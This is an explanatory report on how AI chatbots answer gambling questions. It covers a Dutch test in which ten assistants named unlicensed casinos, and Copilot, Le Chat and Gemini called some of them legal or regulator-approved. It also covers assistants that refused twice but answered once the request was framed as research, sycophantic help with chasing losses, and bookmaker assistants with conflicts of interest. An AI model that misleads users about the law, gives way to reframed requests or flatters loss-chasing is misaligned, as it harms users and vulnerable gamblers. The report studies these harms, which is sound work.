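A Dutch test found that even cautious chatbots could drop their caution after a few questions. *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026) reports that the firm XY Legal Solutions ran the test in August and September 2026. It covered the seven chatbots from the Investigate Europe study plus Perplexity, DeepSeek and Google's AI Mode. The researchers checked every operator the chatbots named against the public register of the KSA, the Dutch gambling regulator.

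*Onderzoek KVA* (Noeken, 2026) tested chatbots with three series of three questions in Dutch. The first series asked for the best online casinos in the Netherlands, then for a top 50, and then which international gambling sites were popular there. The second asked for casinos outside the national self-exclusion register, and the third presented the questions as research. The first series counts as neutral, although asking about "international" sites invites chatbots to name foreign operators.

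*Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (Walsh, 2026) reports that all ten assistants named at least one unlicensed operator, and eight did so in the neutral or second series. Four of them (Le Chat, AI Mode, DeepSeek and Grok) did so after only one question. In the research series, five assistants (Grok, Copilot, Claude, Meta AI and Gemini) refused the first two questions and answered the third. Claude therefore looks safer in a one-question test, like Racing Post's, than in one where the user persists.

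The most serious errors were false statements about the law. Copilot, Le Chat and Gemini presented unlicensed casinos as legal or approved by the regulator. Copilot listed 50 "legal" casinos, some of them unlicensed, and wrongly stated that all were connected to the self-exclusion register. These errors are worse than naming an unlicensed site for someone who knowingly asks for one, because they mislead people who are trying to stay within the law.

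### Who ran the Dutch test

The test appeared under the name of the Keurmerk Verantwoorde Affiliates (KVA), a Dutch quality label for websites that advertise online gambling. These sites, known as affiliates, send gamblers to casinos and earn a commission for each click, registration or deposit (van der Beek, 2026, *Ai‑aanbieders verspreiden valse informatie over illegale goksites*). XY Legal Solutions ran the test and, according to iGB Affiliate, also founded the label. iGB Affiliate put the membership at 81 affiliates and ten gambling operators. SBC News (2025) describes the members as licensed affiliates and operators.

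KVA's members therefore compete with both the chatbots and the unlicensed casinos in the study. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best online casino may not visit an affiliate's website, and a licensed casino loses a customer when someone joins an unlicensed one. Some of the trade press that covered the results has a similar interest, since Walsh's article ends by promoting the publisher's own casino recommendations.

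None of this makes the results false, and anyone can check a named casino against the public register. The interest matters more for the choice of questions and what counted as a failure. KVA described its sample as indicative and warned that answers vary between occasions.

### Different counting rules

The headline results of these tests look alike, but they measure different things.

| Test | Chatbots | What counted | Result |
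|---|---|---|---|
| Prem and Kshirsagar | 5 | An answer that directed the user to a prediction market | 48 of 50 answers |
| Peigné and Portocarrero | 7 | An answer that recommended a site with no licence in Europe | About three quarters of answers |
| Racing Post | 6 | An answer that gave advice instead of declining | 4 of 6 chatbots |
| KVA | 10 | A chatbot that named an unlicensed operator at least once in the whole test | 10 of 10 chatbots |

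The Dutch rule is the strictest, because one bad answer out of nine is enough for a chatbot to fail. Suppose a chatbot names an unlicensed operator in a quarter of its answers, independently each time. The chance of at least one such answer in nine is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. If all ten chatbots behaved this way, there would be a 46% chance that every one of them failed. A result of ten failures out of ten is therefore compatible with three quarters of the answers being fine, but also with much worse behaviour. Only a count of individual answers would show which is closer to the truth.

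A chatbot can name an operator without recommending it. In France, Copilot listed ten casinos that skip identity checks but added that it did not encourage their use and warned of fraud. Counting this answer as a failure is defensible, because a user who wanted such a list would still have got one, but it is a milder failure than calling an unlicensed casino legal.

The tests don't show where the bad recommendations came from. Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, told Investigate Europe that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages, and that models learn the marketing language of those pages in training. Microsoft said Copilot draws on various websites, so some recommendations may come from pages found during a search. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help distinguish between these two sources.

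### What the companies say

OpenAI and Google both prohibit using their models to facilitate real-money gambling advice in their usage policies, according to Birches Health. If that is accurate, the policies forbid the tips that Reed received from ChatGPT and Gemini.

However, a usage policy mainly sets out what customers may do with a product. A company can forbid a use without training its chatbot to refuse every such request. It may also not consider prediction markets gambling, since Kalshi operates under a derivatives regulator. A ban on gambling advice would then be consistent with Google's use of Kalshi and Polymarket data, although Texas defines a bet broadly enough that the state might count prediction markets as gambling.

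OpenAI told Investigate Europe that ChatGPT "is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour", and that it had done so in the reporters' test while offering factual information and lawful alternatives. But Peigné and Portocarrero report that ChatGPT promoted the ten blacklisted casinos in Greece for their "remarkable features". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, even if the company counts a list accompanied by a warning as factual information.

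OpenAI also said it had made ChatGPT better at recognising signs of emotional distress. That might help someone who describes a crisis, but a person with a gambling problem can ask for tips on tonight's matches without sounding distressed.

Microsoft pointed to its automated safety systems, detection of harmful prompts and human review. These were presumably in place when Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X did not respond to Investigate Europe. Anthropic's safeguards seem to work better for casinos than for prediction markets. Claude was the most cautious chatbot in the European test, but it directed the Texan to a prediction market at least eight times in ten.

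When OpenAI introduced advertisements in the Dutch version of ChatGPT in August 2026, it did not allow gambling companies to buy them, as Noeken (2026) reports in *Voorlopig geen gokreclames in ChatGPT*. In the Dutch test, however, ChatGPT named unlicensed casinos in its answers in all three series of questions.

### How often people ask, and what they do next

There appears to be no published survey of how often people ask chatbots for betting tips or for a place to bet, or of how many of those people have a gambling problem. Scripted tests don't measure this, since they only record how a chatbot answers. Bettors wagered $50 million on the Texas race, so the market is large, but that total doesn't show how many of them had consulted a chatbot.

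The tests also measure only the chatbots' answers, not how many people then bet. Suppose 10,000 Texans ask a chatbot where to bet on the race. At the rate in the Princeton study, about 9,600 would get directions to a market. If 1% of those people then bet, that would be 96 bettors, and if 30% did, it would be 2,880.

The gambling industry already tracks what people do after following an affiliate's link, because affiliates earn commission for clicks, registrations and deposits. An exchange or an AI company could count the same steps for links in chatbot answers.

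Even those counts would include people who would have bet anyway. The user in the Princeton test had already chosen a race and a stake, and would probably have found Kalshi through an ordinary search. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare the share of people who bet in similar groups that were and weren't given a link.

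## How betting advice from a model can harm people, and what would reduce the harm

Betting advice from a chatbot is most likely to harm people by leading them to bet more often, or on worse terms, than they otherwise would. The cost of each extra bet is easy to calculate, but the number of extra bets the advice causes can still only be inferred.

The measured harms come from online betting in general. KUNC's *Restrictions to sports gambling in Colorado are signed into law* (2026) cites a UCLA and USC working paper in which personal bankruptcy filings were up to 30% more likely in US states with online sports gambling. Chatbots may also make betting easier, but their effect may not be as large.

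### What ordinary betting costs

Someone who bets £20 a week stakes £1,040 a year. With a 5% bookmaker's margin and no edge, they get back an average of 95.2p per pound (1/1.05), so their expected loss is about £50 a year. If a chatbot makes betting so easy that they place ten £20 bets a week, the expected loss rises to about £495 a year. Models have no proven edge over sports odds, so there is little reason to think that better picks would make up the difference.

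Luck hides these losses, especially from people who bet rarely. If every bet is on an even chance at odds of 1.905, about a third of people who bet once a week will be ahead after a year, compared with about 12% of those who bet ten times a week.

Combining several selections in one bet costs more. Such a bet, called an accumulator in Britain and a parlay in the US, pays only if every selection wins. The bookmaker multiplies the odds together, so the margins compound:

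expected loss per unit staked = 1 − (1 / 1.05)^number of selections

The table assumes that each selection has an even chance and that the results are unrelated.

| Selections in the bet | Chance of winning | Decimal odds | Expected loss | Yearly loss at £20 a week | Yearly loss at £200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.90 | 4.8% | £50 | £495 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.63 | 9.3% | £97 | £967 |
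| 4 | 6.3% | 13.16 | 17.7% | £184 | £1,844 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 47.76 | 25.4% | £264 | £2,639 |

When the selections come from the same match, a customer can't easily work out the bookmaker's margin. Suppose Argentina has a 60% chance of winning and Lionel Messi a 40% chance of scoring. If the two were unrelated, both would happen 24% of the time. But Argentina wins more often when Messi scores, perhaps 80% of the time, so the chance of both is 32%. At odds of 2.80, the bet loses about 10% of the stake on average. Someone who estimated 90% instead of 80% would think the bet slightly profitable.

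Bookmakers can keep much more than 5% of the money people bet. The US bookmaker FanDuel appears to have kept 9.7% of stakes in Massachusetts in the third quarter of 2025, according to its report to the state's regulator. Combined bets probably account for part of that.

Paid tipping tools add another cost. In VICE's *Can AI Help You Make Money Sports Betting?*, the founder of Leans.ai, which charges $299 a month, says its tips win barely more often than the 52.4% needed to break even at standard US odds. If they won 53% of the time, the profit would be about 1.2% of stakes, and a customer would have to bet about $300,000 a year to cover the subscription. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* lists cheaper tools, one from $30 a month and another at $77, but even $30 a month is more than a third of what our £20-a-week bettor stakes, if we treat pounds as dollars.

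### False confidence

A precise probability with fluent reasons can make a bet look well researched when it isn't. For the VICE article, Hayden Vernon started with £100 and followed AI tips for a week. ChatGPT suggested backing a particular Portsmouth player to score, although he hadn't played for the club since 2023. Vernon knew enough about English football to doubt this tip, but he knew nothing about American college basketball, so he trusted Leans.ai when it recommended a bet on it.

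Another tool, DeepBetting, gave an Italian team a 75% chance when the odds implied 67%, and the bet won. All 13 of the tool's tips that Vernon followed won. If each had a true 75% chance, a run like that would happen about one time in 42, so luck played a large part even if the tool's estimates were good. Vernon asked his editor for a second week, raised his stakes on the last weekend, and finished £80 ahead. His experience shows how a good run can lead someone to bet more, though one case can't show how common this is.

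Many bettors are already overconfident. Pempus, in *AI Gambling Bot Study Shows Risks Of LLMs*, cites a 2025 survey in which nine in ten young online bettors in the US believed they could make money from sports gambling. The survey doesn't show that AI caused this belief, but people who hold it have more reason to act on a tip.

Experiments on other kinds of advice have found that people sometimes favor algorithms and sometimes avoid them. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people often abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Betting tips often fail, so this tendency to abandon algorithms might protect some bettors, though not those whose first few tips all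 win.

### Helping someone chase losses

More than half of online sports bettors have tried to win back their losses by betting more, according to figures in *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users could help them chase losses this way.

Suppose a man is £100 down and asks a model for a bet that would recover it. At odds of 1.905 on an even chance, he needs to stake about £111. If he loses, he is £211 down and needs to stake £233. If he is willing to place up to four such bets in total, he has a 15 in 16 chance of getting his £100 back and a 1 in 16 chance of ending up £1,964 down.

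The plan loses only about £23 on average, so an assistant that looked only at the expected loss would miss the danger. Most people who followed the plan would be pleased with the advice, so it would look good if developers judged it by users' ratings.

The request sets a target, and in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, models placed their own bets more recklessly when they had a target. A user's target might affect a model's advice in the same way, but that is only a guess.

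It would be better to explain that having lost £100 doesn't improve the next bet, and to decline to suggest a stake for winning it back.

### Assistants run by bookmakers and exchanges

A bookmaker profits when its customers lose, so it has a conflict of interest when its assistant advises them on whether to bet. FanDuel's assistant, AceAI, answers questions in the betting app and helps customers build bets, including combined ones. According to the Daily Racing Form, it picks from FanDuel's catalogue. A bettor looking for value would want to compare odds from several bookmakers.

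At launch, AceAI was available to about 1% of customers and covered only the NFL and the NBA. Hello Rookie's *FanDuel's AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries* reports that by June 2026 AceAI had received 158,000 queries and was adding soccer for the World Cup. That is still a small number for a company whose spending dashboard attracted about 3.5 million customers in one NFL season.

Exchanges have a milder conflict of interest. They earn fees when customers trade, so they don't need customers to lose. Under the Kalshi fee formula described earlier, someone who buys a 50-cent contract pays a fee of 1.75 cents, or 3.5% of the price, whether or not the contract wins. Even if an exchange's assistant gives honest probabilities, the exchange has a reason not to want it to recommend staying out.

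In 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket both announced partnerships involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Kalshi's co-founder announced a deal in May, but the company retracted the announcement within hours, according to InGame. Polymarket then announced a deal to combine its prices with Grok's analysis. In July, Kalshi announced that it would build Grok into its trading platform to help inform trades, according to Legal Sports Report's *Kalshi To Integrate Elon Musk's xAI Into Prediction Markets*.

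The exchanges have also announced partnerships with Google and Perplexity. It is unclear from the announcements which features are running now, or whether an AI company earns anything when a user follows a link and trades. A payment for each trade would create a much stronger conflict of interest than a fixed fee for data.

The best evidence that a bookmaker might misuse an assistant comes from how bookmakers have used other software. In 2023 the US bookmaker DraftKings had a model that ranked online casino players by their expected losses per promotion, and it steered bonuses towards the highest-ranked players. Tupikova's *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that revealed this.

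For *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), the ProPublica reporter Jake Pearson lost $10,000 while imitating a problem gambler. The day after he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night, DraftKings emailed him about its VIP programme. An assistant trained to increase revenue could also learn to favour customers who lose heavily, although this case did not involve a chatbot.

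An operator can also protect people in ways ChatGPT can't, because it can see their deposits and close their accounts. FanDuel says in its *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026) that it watches for signs of distress in its in-app chat and permanently excludes anyone who mentions having a gambling problem. It also says it doesn't tie VIP managers' pay to how much their customers bet. The letter doesn't mention AceAI, so it isn't clear whether the policy on distress covers conversations with the assistant.

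### Many people with the same tip

Stuart Simms, who runs the company that owns the odds comparison site Oddschecker, told VICE that ChatGPT gives a consensus view of the betting market. If so, many people who ask about the same match may get the same pick. At the World Cup, four chatbots agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches.

A tip given to many people can move the price. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, only 105 Yes contracts were available at 32 cents. If a chatbot told 1,000 people to buy ten each, the first ten people would take nearly all of them. The rest would pay more, and the bet might no longer be worth making.

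People who follow the same tip would also win or lose together. Suppose 10,000 people each bet £20 on the home side in the worked match, at odds of 1.80 with a true chance of 54%. Together they either win £160,000 or lose £200,000. Their total expected loss is £5,600, the same as if they had made equally bad bets on different matches. A shared tip could therefore harm many people on one night, but it doesn't raise anyone's expected loss unless it moves the price. It is therefore a smaller concern than advice that gets people to bet more.

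### Refusals, warnings and better answers

A chatbot could refuse all requests for betting tips. Most of the bets people ask about lose money on average, so most users would lose little from a refusal, while a person with a gambling problem could avoid serious harm. A general chatbot can't reliably tell which users are at risk, because it usually can't check whether someone has barred themselves from gambling or how much they have already lost. This is a good reason to be cautious with everyone.

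Adults in many places can bet legally, and some will bet regardless of what a chatbot says. A person planning a four-match accumulator is better off knowing that it loses about 18p per pound staked on average. If the chatbot won't discuss it, they may go to a tipster or the seller of a paid tool, who has more reason to encourage the bet. It would also be odd for a chatbot to estimate an election result for a student but refuse the same question from a bettor.

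The UK government made a similar argument when it rejected a House of Lords committee's call for a ban on gambling advertising. It argued that a ban would not focus on the most vulnerable gamblers and might leave people less able to recognise an unlicensed site (Bjoerck, 2026, *UK rejects Lords' call for gambling ad ban*). A blanket refusal by chatbots would also not focus on the most vulnerable gamblers, and it could make unlicensed sites harder to recognise if people went looking for casinos elsewhere.

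Warnings are less restrictive, but the evidence on them here is thin. After a week of heavy losses, Pearson received his first responsible gambling prompt from DraftKings. The law required the prompt regardless of how he had been betting, so the company had not yet responded to his behaviour. He clicked "I Understand" and carried on, but he was deliberately imitating a problem gambler, and a real one might have heeded the prompt.

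Few customers use tools that they must switch on themselves. In FanDuel's Massachusetts figures, 4.2% used a deposit limit and 0.7% a limit on wagers, though 28.5% looked at the spending dashboard. *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the state requires online operators to use automated triggers, with three stages of intervention. A general chatbot has no access to a user's deposits, but it could respond to repeated requests in one evening, or to a user who wants to win back lost money.

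The most useful answer would include the price, the break-even probability, the uncertainty and the option not to bet. In the worked match, the home side's chance of winning is about 54%, just below the 55.6% needed to break even, so not betting is the better choice.

The away side is a harder case, because it looks like a good bet on the model's own numbers. Giving the market's estimate two thirds of the weight cuts the expected profit from 15% to 3%, which is well within the likely error. The answer should start from this lower figure and include a warning that the advantage may not exist.

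Even a careful answer could make a poor bet look better researched by adding more numbers. It would also not be enough for someone with a gambling problem. A sensible compromise would be for the model to explain prices to adults in general, but stop suggesting bets or stakes once a user mentions a gambling problem or asks for help recovering losses. Some users would then learn not to mention their gambling problem. FanDuel's policy of permanent exclusion has the same weakness, and gives customers a stronger reason to hide a problem.

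### Rules on AI in gambling

Most rules and bills on AI in gambling concern how licensed operators treat their customers, so they would do little about betting tips from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The SAFE Bet Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban operators from using AI to track customers' gambling habits and offer them individual promotions, or to create products such as microbets, which are bets on small events within a match. The office of Paul Tonko, one of its sponsors, says the bill would also limit customers to five deposits in 24 hours and require affordability checks for wagers above $1,000 a day. Steptoe, a law firm, listed the bill as introduced in March 2026, and ConsumerAffairs' *Lawmakers push for federal sports betting safeguards* reports that its sponsors were still promoting it in April.

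The CFTC sent its final rule on prediction markets to the White House for review in November. ReadWrite's *CFTC sends final prediction market rule to White House* (2026) explains that the rule determines which contracts the agency may prohibit on public interest grounds. The rule could remove some bets, but banning those would not regulate advice about the others.

New York has come closest to regulating betting assistants. On 9 October 2026, its gaming commission formally proposed to stop companies from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). The proposal covers every gambling licensee in the state, according to Tupikova's *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers* (2026). A March draft, described by Gaming Intelligence, also covered wagers and wager amounts suggested by AI. A ban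 with that wording could apply to an assistant like AceAI even when the customer asks for the suggestion, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot company without a gambling licence.

A Connecticut bill would have stopped sports betting platforms from using AI to create targeted offers or new gambling products, or to track a person's bets except to identify problem gamblers, according to Connecticut OLR's *An Act Concerning Gaming* (2026), an analysis by the legislature's research office. The House removed these limits, and the law approved on 19 May contains no rule on AI. The law orders a study of prediction markets, including their effects on problem gambling, by February 2027. Similar bills in Illinois and Oklahoma stalled in 2025.

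Other state regulators are still gathering information. After the New York Times report, the Massachusetts commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey how every licensed operator uses AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). Maine has no rule on AI in gambling, and its regulator says it is monitoring the issue (Tupikova, 2026, *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*).

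A separate Connecticut law regulates chatbots directly by requiring AI companies to monitor them for signs of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to MLex's *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions* (2026). A state could add signs of problem gambling to a law like this. The Texas law on AI systems that encourage crime also applies to developers, but only if they intend their systems to encourage it.

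The British government has agreed to close a gap in the Gambling Act that limits ministers' powers over online gambling advertising. The change may not help with chatbots, because a chatbot's unpaid recommendation might not count as an advertisement. The UK Gambling Commission told Peigné and Portocarrero that it took the concerns about chatbots seriously, and described protecting consumers from unlicensed overseas operators as a priority.

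The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm. The ban might cover an assistant that pushes a vulnerable person to keep gambling, but probably not an ordinary answer to a request for a tip. Most of the Act's provisions were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, though EU negotiators had agreed in the spring to change some of them, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the European Parliament, told Investigate Europe that chatbots can become "supercharged search engines" without the safeguards of ordinary search.

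### A study that would measure the harm

A randomised trial could measure how much harm the advice does. Researchers would recruit adults who already bet and, with their consent, collect records from all their betting accounts. One group would use an ordinary chatbot. A second would use a version that gives the odds, the break-even probability and the option not to bet, and a third would use a version that declines to give tips. A fourth group would get no chatbot, to test whether access to one increases betting.

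The main measure should be the amount staked, because luck makes a single year's profit or loss a poor guide. If people staked £1,040 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2,000, a trial would need about 1,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. Researchers should also record the share of combined bets, deposits made soon after losses, and scores on a standard questionnaire about problem gambling, because an increase in stakes alone might be harmless for someone who can afford it.

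It would be wrong to give betting tips to people with gambling problems who weren't already getting them. Researchers could instead study those who already use a chatbot for tips, offering half of them a more protective version and checking whether that half bets less than the other.

FanDuel may already have data for a simpler test, because it first gave AceAI to only about 1% of its customers. If it chose them at random, it could compare their later stakes, losses and combined bets with everyone else's. One per cent of the 3.5 million people who used its dashboard would be 35,000, far more than most trials could recruit. Massachusetts could ask for that comparison as part of its survey of how operators use AI.
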